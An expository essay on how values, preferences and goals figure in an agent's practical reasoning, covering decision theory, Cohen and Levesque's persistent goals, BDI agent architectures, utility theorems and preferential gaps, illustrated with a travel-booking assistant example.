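# Values, preferences and goals in an agent's practical reasoning

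## What an agent reasons from when it decides what to do

Practical reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion is what to do. A person choosing between a bus and a taxi is doing it, and so is software that picks a ticket for its user. Philosophers contrast it with theoretical reasoning, whose conclusion is what to believe. Working out whether the trains will run on Sunday is an example of theoretical reasoning.

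An agent is any person or system that can deliberate and act. It needs factual beliefs to decide what to do, but those beliefs do not settle the decision. Two travellers with the same beliefs about timetables and prices can sensibly choose different trains. Something must also make one course of action better than another for the agent, and the literature offers three main candidates. A value is a general standard, such as honesty or thrift, by which an agent judges many different options. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option or outcome against another. A goal is a condition on the world, met or not met, that an agent has set itself to bring about or keep. Much of the dispute is over whether an agent needs all three, or whether one of them, properly understood, accounts for the others.

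Philosophers also disagree about where practical reasoning ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, Joseph Raz holds that it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, John Broome that it can end in an intention, and Jonathan Dancy that it can end in the action itself. For a travel assistant, these would be judging that a certain flight is the best choice, intending to book it, and booking it. All three views leave open what the reasoning starts from.

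What an agent reasons from varies a good deal from case to case. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, collected sixteen examples, three of which fit goals, preferences and values fairly well. A traveller planning how to get to the airport has a goal and a set of actions with known effects, and looks for a sequence of them that reaches the goal. A cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten has clear preferences among a few outcomes and only needs to weigh those outcomes by their probabilities. A factory scheduler has to meet order dates, shorten the time work spends in process, keep the machines busy and avoid disruption. Thomason doubts that anyone can combine these four demands into a single utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes that reproduces a preference ordering), since sales staff and production managers would weigh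 them differently. He lists all four as goals, but most are matters of degree and so are closer to values as defined above.

Such mixing of terms is common. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), a formal proposal, defines values as desirable goals and then uses them to calculate how strongly an agent prefers one state of the world to another. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), a goal is a set of requirements paired with a number for the gain from achieving it. Running a hospital requires medics, water and medicines and has a gain of 25, while organising a camp for survivors requires a secure area and a shelter and has a gain of 18. On the definitions above, only the requirements belong to the goal. The difference between 25 and 18 records a preference, and neither number is a value in the sense of a general standard.

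### A trip to a conference

In a hypothetical example, a software assistant is booking Ana's trip to a conference. Her goal is to be in the city by 09:00 on Monday, though she could also attend by video from home. Her values are environmental care, thrift and family time. The assistant reasons from her goal and values because it acts on her behalf.

| Option | Leaves | Arrives | Price | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
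| Night train | Sunday 14:00 | Monday 08:00 | €180 | 40 kg |
| Flight | Sunday 20:00 | Sunday 23:00 | €120 | 250 kg |
| Video | stays at home | stays at home | €0 | 0 kg |

Decision theorists usually describe such a choice with a table of actions and states, a practice that Johanna Thoma traces to Leonard Savage's 1954 work. A state is a feature of the world that the agent cannot control and may be unsure of, such as whether the night train runs more than an hour late. Each combination of an action and a state yields an outcome. Ana's three actions and these two states make six combinations but only four different outcomes, because a late train makes no difference to her if she flies or stays at home.

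An outcome is a description of how things turn out, detailed enough to cover everything the agent cares about in the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone buying either lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome, and the description has to include the weather. In Ana's case, it has to include her arrival time, the price, the emissions and her hours at home, but it can omit the colour of the seats.

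A proposition is something that can be true or false, and here it is the set of outcomes in which it is true. "Ana is in the city by 09:00 on Monday" contains two of the four outcomes, the punctual train and the flight. Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory is the main philosophical alternative to Savage's, made propositions the objects of both belief and desire, and treated actions as propositions that the agent can make true. His approach lets beliefs, preferences and goals all concern the same things. The assistant can believe that Ana will arrive in time, Ana can prefer arriving in time to arriving late, and she can have arriving in time as her goal.

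### What each input settles and leaves open

From here on, we assume that the train is punctual. Ana's goal then rules out only video, since she would still be at home on Monday morning. The train gets her there with an hour to spare and the flight with ten, but a goal is a condition that either holds or fails, so the nine extra hours make no difference to whether she achieves it. A goal does bring commitment, the disposition to keep it until it is achieved, becomes impossible or is no longer supported by its reason. This keeps Ana from reconsidering whether to go, but doesn't help her choose how to get there.

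An agent needs more than a goal to judge whether a plan is good. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock describes goals as partial descriptions of how the world might be. A plan that fits the description also has other effects, which can make it a bad plan. Suppose you want a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers you one if you eat a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would achieve your goal, but ice cream after a pickle is worth much less to you than ice cream alone.

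*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) presents a small formal model in which a robot has the goal of reaching a pharmacy and can take one of three routes. The first cuts through a neighbour's garden, which compromises the neighbour's privacy. The second keeps to the normal path but crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which compromises safety. The third uses the crosswalk but then goes through water, which is bad for the robot. All three routes achieve the goal, so the goal alone cannot determine which one to take. The model therefore adds values, treated as abstract standards, and ranks safety first, the robot's good condition second and privacy last. Under this ranking, the safety argument for the crosswalk defeats the objection about the water, so the robot has a reason to take the third route, even though it is the longest.

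Software that books trips has to close this gap even when its user gives no guidance. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four web agents, language-model systems that operate websites for a user, on 14 tasks across copies of well-known sites, including one modelled on Google Flights. Some instructions included a general value such as universalism, and others a concrete preference such as choosing vegan options. When the instructions included neither, the agents took the shortest path through the site and leaned towards frugality and conformity. Adding a value or a preference changed what they chose and led them to use more of the sites' filters, although discounts and advertisements frequently overrode the instruction. If told only to get Ana to the city by 09:00, such an agent might well book the €120 flight without any sign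 that she cares more about €60 than about 210 kg of CO2.

An agent can act directly on a ranking of the options. If Ana ranks the flight first, the train second and video last, the assistant can book the flight without further reasoning. But the assistant has no record of why she chose that order. She may prefer the flight because it is cheaper, because it gives her six more hours at home on Sunday, or because she sleeps badly on trains. If the train fare then falls to €90, price favours the train but the other possible reasons still favour the flight, so the assistant cannot tell whether to change the booking.

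*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this complaint more generally, arguing that preference is a "thin" concept, with no content beyond the idea that one thing is better than another, so a list of someone's preferences is a poor guide to what they would want among new options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory likewise notes that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, cannot describe the reasons behind a preference. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have tried to supply those reasons by making preferences depend on the properties that an agent sees in each option. Ana's ranking would have settled the matter if it had also covered a €90 train, as a defender of preferences can point out. But someone has to produce that longer ranking, and asking Ana about every possible fare is impractical.

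Her values carry over to new fares. Judged by thrift, a €90 train is better than a €120 flight, and nobody needs to ask her again. But her values can conflict. At the original prices, the train emits 210 kg less CO2, while the flight is €60 cheaper and leaves her six more hours at home. Here each value is matched to one measurable quantity by a grounding function, which is a rule stating how far an outcome or action meets a given value in a given setting. The flight is better on two of the three values, but that doesn't settle the choice, because a large difference on one value may outweigh small differences on the other two, and her values don't specify how many euros or hours a kilogram of CO2 is worth.

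Video is the cheapest option, emits nothing and keeps Ana with her family, so it ranks first on all three of her values. An assistant that considered only those values would always choose video over travel. Either her goal contributes something that her values lack, or she has another value, perhaps contact with colleagues, that explains why she set the goal. Deciding between these explanations is a small instance of the dispute over reduction.

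### Four senses of reduction

To reduce one notion to another is to account for it in terms of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains that this implies the second notion is in some way more basic. Philosophers of science have mostly discussed reductions between theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* lists three models: translating one theory into the language of another, deriving its laws from the other's laws, and using one theory to explain everything the other explained. A slightly different list of four is more useful for values, preferences and goals, because decision theory and software design each add their own sense of "reduction".

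Reduction by definition holds when one notion gives the meaning of another. For example, someone might propose that valuing thrift just means preferring the cheaper of two options, all else being equal. This claim is demanding because one clear counterexample defeats it. Carl Hempel accepted a looser standard for science, under which the two terms need only apply to the same things, even if their meanings differ.

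Reduction by representation requires only that one structure reproduce the choices an agent makes on the basis of another. An assistant that assigns 1 to every outcome in which Ana is in the city by 09:00 and 0 to every other outcome, then picks the highest number, will avoid video just as an assistant with the goal of having her there by then would. Such results can be mathematically powerful and still reveal little about what goes on inside the agent. Frank Ramsey and Savage each showed that a sufficiently rich and orderly set of preferences fixes a numerical scale of value, but Pollock points out that this does not show that people recover the scale from their preferences and reason with it. A match in choices also does not show which structure is more basic.

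In a reduction by derivation, the agent or its designer uses beliefs to compute one thing from another. Suppose an hour at home on Sunday is worth €10 to Ana. The flight then beats the train by €60 in price and €60 in time, so the train, which saves 210 kilograms of CO2, comes out ahead only if avoiding a kilogram is worth more than about 57 cents to her (€120 divided by 210). Once Ana says how much avoiding a kilogram is worth to her, the assistant can work out her preference between train and flight from her values and the timetable. The calculation assumes that all three values fit on one scale, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions. It also ranks video first, so it does not reproduce Ana's whole ranking.

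Reduction by replacement works when a designer can drop a notion without loss. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, when they could explain combustion by oxygen. Definition is different, because a successfully defined notion is as real as whatever defines it. Pollock discusses software planners that assign a number to every complete state of the world and search for the best action in each. These planners do not need goals, and neither would Ana's assistant, which has only three outcomes to compare. But 300 yes-or-no features produce 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰, and Pollock argues that an agent facing so many needs goals, because it has to pick out a few conditions worth changing and plan towards those. His argument is weaker against a system that learns an approximate scoring rule, because such a system does not have to list every state.

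A reduction can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, as Savage's treatment of belief shows. He proposed that believing rain more likely than snow amounts to preferring to stake a good prize on rain rather than on snow. This works very well as a representation, because if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they fix a unique set of probabilities for its beliefs. It works less well as a definition, because a person indifferent between all outcomes would have no preference between the two bets but could still think rain more likely. Savage's axioms exclude such a person, and there may be no one like that, but a definition of belief ought to allow for the possibility.

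Preference rankings and numerical values differ in a similar way. The results of Ramsey and Savage allow a theorist to recover the numbers from the ranking, but an agent that stored only the ranking would need far more entries. Pollock calculates that an agent with 150 simple things to care about would need a ranking of at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, because it would have to rank their combinations too. An agent that stores numbers can add them when needed and keep separate entries for exceptions, such as the ice cream after the pickle, so about 300 entries are enough. This saving depends on such exceptions being rare. The numbers are also attached to particular situations, such as having ice cream, so the calculation doesn't settle whether a general standard like thrift reduces to preferences.

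## Goals: conditions an agent is committed to bringing about

A goal divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that do not. Ana's goal of being in the city by 09:00 on Monday separates the punctual train and the flight from the late train and video. Treating a goal as the set of outcomes that meet it also shows how two goals are related. Suppose Ana also wants to eat with her family at 18:00 on Sunday. The train leaves at 14:00 and the flight at 20:00, so only the flight achieves both goals. If her second goal were instead to stay at home all Monday, no outcome would achieve both, and the goals would be inconsistent. One goal can also entail another, as arriving by 09:00 entails arriving by noon. In *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, Morreale, Bonura and colleagues use both relations in PRACTIONIST, their framework for programming agents. A PRACTIONIST agent does not plan separately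 for a goal that one of its current goals entails, because achieving the current goal will also achieve the entailed one.

### Conditions over time

An agent may want a condition to hold at some point in the future or throughout. Temporal logic expresses such conditions by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), built a theory of goals and intentions on such a logic, and Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restated and revised the theory. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a possible world is a complete sequence of events, and a proposition can be true at one moment in the sequence and false at another. "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p is true now or becomes true after further events. "Always p", written □p, is true if p is true now and at every later moment. Either operator can define the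 other, because p is always true exactly when p is not eventually false (□p = ¬◇¬p).

Arriving in the city is an achievement goal for Ana, because she wants to bring about something that is not yet true. Having a valid passport whenever she is abroad is a maintenance goal, which has the form "always p".

For an achievement goal, Cohen and Levesque use "later p", which means that p is false now but eventually true. "Eventually p" does not quite fit, because it is already true if p is true now. Neither expression includes a deadline. A plan that got Ana to the city on Wednesday would satisfy "eventually Ana is in the city", so the deadline has to be part of p. The logic allows this because some of its formulas refer to particular times.

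Each world in this logic has only one future. An agent that is unsure what will happen considers several worlds possible, such as one where the night train is on time and one where it is late. Other theories use branching time, where a single moment has several possible continuations. According to Creel, designers generally need branching time when they have to represent every way a process could unfold, but linear time is simpler.

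### What commitment adds

A proposition is an agent's goal only if the agent is committed to making it true. "Ana is in the city by 09:00 on Monday" is equally true or false for Ana and her neighbour, but it isn't a goal for the neighbour, who doesn't care where she is. The standard account of commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 planning theory. Bratman points out that we use intention to describe both actions, as when someone breaks a cup intentionally, and minds, as when someone intends to travel next week. His theory is mainly about intentions for the future.

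Suppose Ana decides on Friday to take Sunday's flight. Her intention settles how she will travel, so she stops comparing the flight with the train. It also filters out later options that conflict with it. If a friend invites her to a concert on Sunday night, she declines, however much she would enjoy it. The intention also prompts means-end reasoning, which is reasoning about how to achieve something already decided on. She now has to work out how to get to the airport and when to pack.

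In a 1994 survey of agent theories, Wooldridge and Jennings list seven properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman. Several of them link intention to belief. For example, an agent believes that what it intends is possible and does not believe that it will fail to achieve it. Agents also keep track of whether they are succeeding and tend to try again after a failure. If the airline's website crashes while Ana is paying, she will normally reload the page, while someone who merely liked the idea of flying might not.

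Bratman's case of choosing between two equally good options shows most clearly what commitment adds. Suppose two airlines fly to the city at 20:00 on Sunday, with the same price, emissions and arrival time, and Ana is indifferent between them. Her ranking gives her no reason to pick one over the other, but she has to pick one to get there. Once she settles on the first airline, she has a reason to look up its terminal and baggage rules and can ignore the other's. Her ranking is still tied, so an assistant that knew only the ranking could not tell which terminal to send her taxi to.

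Deciding on an airline often changes her preferences, since switching would then cost her something, particularly after she has paid. But she may decide days before she pays for anything, when switching would still cost her almost nothing, and she can already plan her journey around that airline. Whether a further preference for sticking to decisions could explain why she can plan this way depends on how far goals reduce to preferences in general.

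Commitment also helps agents with limited time. As Creel notes, an agent that acts without planning gets poor results, and one that constantly reconsiders never gets anything done. But it is difficult to say when an agent should give up a goal.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque answer this with the notion of a persistent goal. For an agent x and a proposition p, the definition has three clauses:

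- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is false now.
- GOAL(x, LATER p): x wants p to be false now and true later.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)): before x stops wanting p to be true later, x comes to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The GOAL operator applies to whatever is true in all the worlds the agent has chosen, and the agent can choose only worlds it believes possible. This technical sense of "goal" does not by itself involve commitment, so a persistent goal is closer to a goal in the ordinary sense.

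On Friday, Ana wants to be in the city by 09:00 on Monday and believes that she is not there yet. If this is a persistent goal, she will not give it up just because she feels tired or a friend has a spare concert ticket. She can give it up if she believes that a strike has stopped every train and flight, even if the report she heard is false.

The definition also explains why agents stop pursuing goals they have achieved. Once Ana believes that she has arrived, she is in the city in every world she considers possible. She can choose only among those worlds, so she cannot choose one where she is absent now and arrives later, and arriving later can no longer be her goal.

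Cohen and Levesque define intention as a kind of persistent goal. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes actions done by accident. If Ana presses the "buy" button while trying to close the window, she has not carried out an intention to buy a ticket.

As it stands, the definition makes agents too stubborn. Suppose the organisers cancel the conference, but the trains and flights still run. Ana has not reached the city but still could, so a persistent goal would keep her travelling to a cancelled event. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) therefore lets an agent adopt intentions relative to its other beliefs and goals. The agent can then also drop a goal when it comes to believe that the reason for it no longer holds. If Ana's goal is relative to the belief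 that the conference will take place, she can give it up when she hears of the cancellation. One agent's goal can also be relative to another's. This suits an assistant, which should stop looking for tickets as soon as Ana decides not to go.

How firmly Ana is committed to her goal depends on the reason for it. If the goal were relative to the belief that she had nothing better to do on Monday, she could drop it whenever something more attractive came up, and it would constrain her little more than her current ranking does. A reason such as "the conference will take place" commits her much more firmly. The reason may be another goal or, on some views, one of her values.

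A different weakness concerns effort. Cohen and Levesque prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent has a persistent goal that p be true, p will become true. The agent must always be right when it believes that p is true, and it must not come to believe that p is impossible before dropping the goal. They also assume that no agent pursues an achievement goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop this one. It can do so only once it believes that p is true, and since that belief is correct, p must have become true.

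In a counterexample by Munindar Singh, which Creel reports, Singh himself has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never comes to believe this impossible and always recognises correctly whether Kohl is there, the theorem implies that Kohl will eventually reach the summit, even if neither man does anything about it. The theorem relies on the assumption that agents always give up their goals eventually, and the definition of a persistent goal does not require an agent to look for a way to achieve it. On Bratman's account, intentions do prompt this means-end reasoning. Creel's revision replaces the assumption with more limited ones and has agents act intentionally when they can form plans to bring about their goals.

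### The dentist and the side-effect problem

Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and expects the filling to hurt. The filling is one of her goals, but the pain does not seem to be. A theory of goals has a side-effect problem if it implies that everything an agent expects to result from her goals is also one of her goals.

Under Cohen and Levesque's GOAL operator, anything an agent believes will result from her goal is also a goal. Suppose a dental patient has the goal of getting a filling and believes that it will cause pain. The filling then causes pain in every world she considers possible, including the ones she has chosen. She gets a filling in all the chosen worlds, so she is in pain in all of them, and GOAL applies to both the filling and the pain.

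The definition of a persistent goal avoids this result in many cases, because the patient would stop "wanting" the pain under conditions other than those the definition allows. If the dentist offers her an anaesthetic and she comes to believe that the filling will be painless, pain no longer occurs in all the worlds she has chosen. She has dropped the goal without believing that she has already been in pain or that she never will be, so it was not persistent. The pain is also not a persistent goal if she arrives with a toothache, because she then does not believe that she is free of pain.

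Creel says that this solution is not perfect. If nobody offers an anaesthetic, the patient expects pain until she feels it. She therefore "wants" pain later, in the technical sense, until she believes she is in pain. The definition requires nothing more, so pain still counts as one of her persistent goals. This happens because the definition depends only on how her beliefs and goals actually develop. If commitment is a disposition, it also matters what she would do if things went differently. She would gladly accept an anaesthetic, and if the filling turned out to be painless, she would not look for another way to get hurt. She therefore has no disposition to bring about the pain, and it is not her goal.

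Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* that the dentist's patient does intend some pain, because she either knows that pain is a necessary way to get better or is a masochist. This is plausible when the pain is a means to something else. If a dentist presses on each tooth to find the bad one, the patient may well want the pressing to hurt, and may ask the dentist to press harder if it doesn't. But the pain of a filling doesn't help fill the tooth, so it is better described as a side effect that she accepts.

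### Desires, goals and BDI agents

Desires can conflict. Ana can want to spend Sunday evening at a reception in the city and also want to spend it at home, without planning to do either. Once she commits to one, she has to set the other aside. A person can have inconsistent goals by mistake, but then they cannot carry out all their plans.

Designers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents build this difference into software. A BDI program stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires it might pursue and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing. It typically runs in a loop, in which it generates options, adds some of them to its intentions, carries out the next step of a plan, takes in new information and drops any intentions it has achieved or now believes impossible. A goal, in the sense of a condition an agent is committed to bringing about, corresponds most closely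 to an intention here, although many BDI authors use "goal" for an option the agent has not yet adopted.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as basic and not reducible to belief and desire, whereas Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of belief, choice and time. Rao and Georgeff's approach lets a designer describe different kinds of agent by changing how long their intentions last. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent drops it if the agent no longer has the underlying goal.

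In Morreale and colleagues' PRACTIONIST, a goal consists of a success condition and a possibility condition. When an agent desires a goal, it checks whether it believes the goal is possible and consistent with the goals it is already pursuing. If so, the desire becomes an intention. If the new goal is possible but conflicts with a current one, the agent adopts the new goal only if it prefers it to the current one, which it then drops. Apart from such cases, the agent is single-minded by default.

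The PRACTIONIST rule gives preferences more power than they have in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Suppose Ana's assistant is pursuing her goal of attending a conference when she tells it that she would also like to spend Monday at home. If the assistant has recorded that she prefers a day at home to the conference, it abandons the conference. A persistent goal would have survived, because the conference is still taking place and she could still get there. The PRACTIONIST rule is more flexible, but frequent changes of preference could leave an agent with several half-finished plans.

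Not all BDI software represents goals explicitly. Morreale and colleagues report that several platforms treat a goal as an event that starts a plan, or as the plan itself. Such an agent can run a booking procedure but has no separate description of what the procedure is for. If the procedure fails, it cannot check whether the goal is still possible or whether something else has already achieved it.

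The programming language GOAL avoids this by storing goals as descriptions of states. In a standard example, an agent stacks lettered blocks on a table. Block a starts on block b, and the goal is a tower with a on top, e in the middle and b on the table. One rule lets the agent move a block if the move puts it in its final position, and another lets it move a misplaced block to the table. The agent compares its beliefs with its goals and picks any move the rules allow, so the programmer doesn't write out the sequence of moves.

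GOAL agents are blindly committed by default, so they drop a goal only once they have completely achieved it. This works well with blocks, which the agent can usually rearrange, but less well with deadlines. If Ana misses her flight and is still at home after 09:00, an assistant with only the default strategy would keep the goal of getting her to her destination by 09:00. Its programmer would have to add a way to drop goals that have become impossible.

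A smaller difference is that Cohen and Levesque require an agent with an achievement goal to believe that it has not achieved the goal, whereas GOAL requires only that the agent not believe it has. If the assistant loses contact with Ana and has no idea whether she has arrived, her arrival is still an achievement goal in GOAL, but not under Cohen and Levesque's definition. GOAL's condition seems better here, since the assistant should keep checking.

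### Goals from a ranked list

Governatori and colleagues object to BDI agents for a different reason. A designer usually gives such an agent its desires and intentions separately, and only afterwards checks whether they are consistent with each other and with its beliefs. The researchers propose to derive all of these attitudes from one ranked list of acceptable outcomes. In their example, Alice is thinking about what to do on Saturday. She would most like to visit John. If that is impossible, she would visit her parents, and if that is impossible too, she would watch a film at home. They write this as a rule:

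saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

The symbol ⊙ means that the next outcome is the best alternative when the previous one is unavailable. Every outcome on the list is a desire unless a stronger rule supports its opposite. Alice's goal is her highest-ranked desire, here visiting John. Her intention is the highest-ranked outcome that her beliefs do not rule out. If she knows that John is away, visiting him is still her goal, but she intends to visit her parents. A social intention must also not break any rule or law. If John is at home but under house arrest that forbids visits, Alice's intention is to visit him, but her social intention is to visit her parents.

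These definitions use "goal" in a weaker sense than Bratman or Cohen and Levesque would. Alice can have the goal of visiting John while knowing that it is impossible, and she need not act on the goal. An intention under these definitions is closer to a goal in the usual sense.

This reduction by derivation has clear advantages. The designer writes one list where a conventional system might need separate rules for desires, goals and intentions, and the agent can work out what to do when its first choice fails. The time needed to compute all these attitudes also provably grows only in proportion to the size of the set of facts and rules.

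Alice's intention depends on more than the ranked list. Her beliefs determine which outcomes are available, the norms determine which are permitted, and a separate ordering of the rules settles conflicts between them. If John is ill, for instance, then under a second rule Alice should not visit him, or should at least keep the visit short. She visits him only because she gives more weight to the rule that puts him first.

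Even with these inputs, the derivation leaves out commitment. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot represent an agent keeping a goal over time or dropping it once achieved. It derives Alice's intentions from the facts it currently has. Suppose she learns on the way to her parents that John has come home early. The framework then derives an intention to visit John, even if she is already at her parents' door. An agent with a persistent goal of visiting her parents would carry on, unless she had adopted that goal only on the condition that John was away.

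The framework also has trouble with equally good options. If two rules support incompatible outcomes and Alice has no way to decide between them, neither rule produces a goal. With one rule for each airline and no priority between them, Ana would have no goal of taking either of the two identical flights. A programmer could break the tie by giving one rule priority, but that choice would not come from Ana's ranking.

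## Preferences: comparisons between options

Unlike goals, preferences always compare one thing with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes them as subjective comparative evaluations, where "subjective" means that they belong to an agent. "Ana prefers trains to planes" reports a preference in this sense, but "Ana thinks trains are good" does not.

Logicians usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as good as B by the agent's lights. They define the other relations from it:

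- Strict preference (A ≻ B): A ≽ B holds, but B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference (A ~ B): both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.
- Preferential gap (A ∥ B): neither holds.

Most theories add two conditions. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so it rules out preferential gaps.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money.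 A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer. An academic who foresaw all three offers would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson also constructs pumps that work on agents with foresight.

Transitivity is harder to defend for indifference. Imagine a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. A drinker who can't taste a single grain may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

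### What a utility function describes

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. As Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

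Suppose Ana's colleague Ben prefers the flight to the night train and the train to attending by video. Under independence, mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome preserves the preference between them, so Ben must also prefer a coin toss between flight and video to a coin toss between train and video. Under continuity, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, so Ben must prefer a gamble between flight and video to the train if the flight is likely enough, and prefer the train if the flight is unlikely enough.

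These axioms make it possible to measure Ben's preferences. We can assign the flight a utility of 1 and video a utility of 0, then ask Ben what chance of the flight, with video otherwise, would be just as good to him as the train. If he says 80%, the train has a utility of 0.8. We can then use these utilities to predict his preferences between options he has never considered. For example, an even chance of the flight or the train has an expected utility of 0.9, so he should prefer it to an 85% chance of the flight with video otherwise.

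The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Assigning 20 to video, 84 to the train and 100 to the flight would give the same predictions. On either scale, the step from video to train is four times the step from train to flight, and only such comparisons of differences are meaningful.

The utility function describes Ben's ordering but doesn't explain it. The flight has a utility of 1 because he prefers it to everything else on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once generally took utility to be an amount of pleasure, which could explain why someone preferred one thing to another. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough, and economists came to treat preference as basic and utility as a way of recording it. In this later sense, saying that Ben flies because flying has more utility for him only repeats that he prefers to fly.

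### Three meanings of "prefers"

Suppose Carla will be driving home after dinner. She enjoys wine more than water, but she judges that water is the better choice tonight. She also tends to take the wine when a waiter offers both. Whether she prefers wine depends on whether "prefers" refers to a liking, an all-things-considered judgement or a disposition to choose.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. This is attractive because anyone can observe what Carla drinks. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a mental account, on which a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning one that includes everything that matters to the agent about the alternatives. On this account Carla prefers water, because her evaluation includes the drive home as well as her enjoyment of wine.

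Hausman's main argument against defining preferences by choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. A man who boards the Brighton train because he thinks it is going to Oxford doesn't prefer Brighton to Oxford. To learn his preference from his choice, an observer has to know where he thought the train was going. People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

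The economist Amartya Sen showed that the options on offer can affect what a choice means. At a friend's house, Erna can have an apple, the last piece of fruit in the basket, or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. If we infer her preferences directly from her choices, they seem to reverse, since she picks nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other. This violates a common condition on rational choice, that removing an unchosen option should not change what the agent chooses. But Erna's behaviour makes sense, because she wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

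A defender of Samuelson can describe the outcomes more finely, so that taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two are different outcomes. Erna's choices are then consistent. But to draw this distinction, the observer has to know that she cares about politeness, which her choices alone don't reveal. Gustafsson adds that if theorists could split outcomes without limit, any series of choices would count as consistent. He would distinguish two outcomes only when a rational agent may care about the difference between them.

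The options on offer can also give an agent information. In another case, a guest accepts a friend's offer of tea rather than going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest likes tea as much as before but has learned something about the friend.

Many machine-learning systems nevertheless infer preferences from choices. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, they usually assume that people choose better options more often but make mistakes, with the probability of choosing c given by

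P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, the choice is random. If β is 1 and one of two options has an expected utility one unit higher than the other, the person picks it about 73% of the time. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so the same data fit someone who usually picks what she prefers and someone who usually picks what she likes less. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favouring simpler models does not remove this kind of ambiguity. The system has to assume something about how choices relate to preferences before it can learn a person's preferences from her choices.

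Whether software has preferences depends on what preferences are. Those who take them to be states of mind often deny that machines have any, though a machine may behave as if it did. Functionalists identify a preference by its role, such as guiding how an agent evaluates options and moving it to act. On their view, a ranking that a software assistant consults when it books a ticket could be a preference. Economists who only want to predict demand can often leave the question open, as Johanna Thoma has argued.

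### Preferential gaps

Ana has compared the €180 night train with the €120 flight and prefers neither. If the airline cuts the fare to €115, she prefers the cheaper flight to the original one but still can't rank it against the train. This suggests that she has a preferential gap between the train and the €120 flight, rather than being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, she should prefer the €115 flight to the train, because she prefers it to the €120 flight.

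Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by asking whether a slight improvement to one option would settle the choice. A €5 discount on one of two identical 20:00 flights on different airlines would settle it. Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither may well still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg.

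No single utility function can represent such a gap. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so those two would also have to be equal. Ana's train would likewise need the same utility as both the €120 and the €115 flight.

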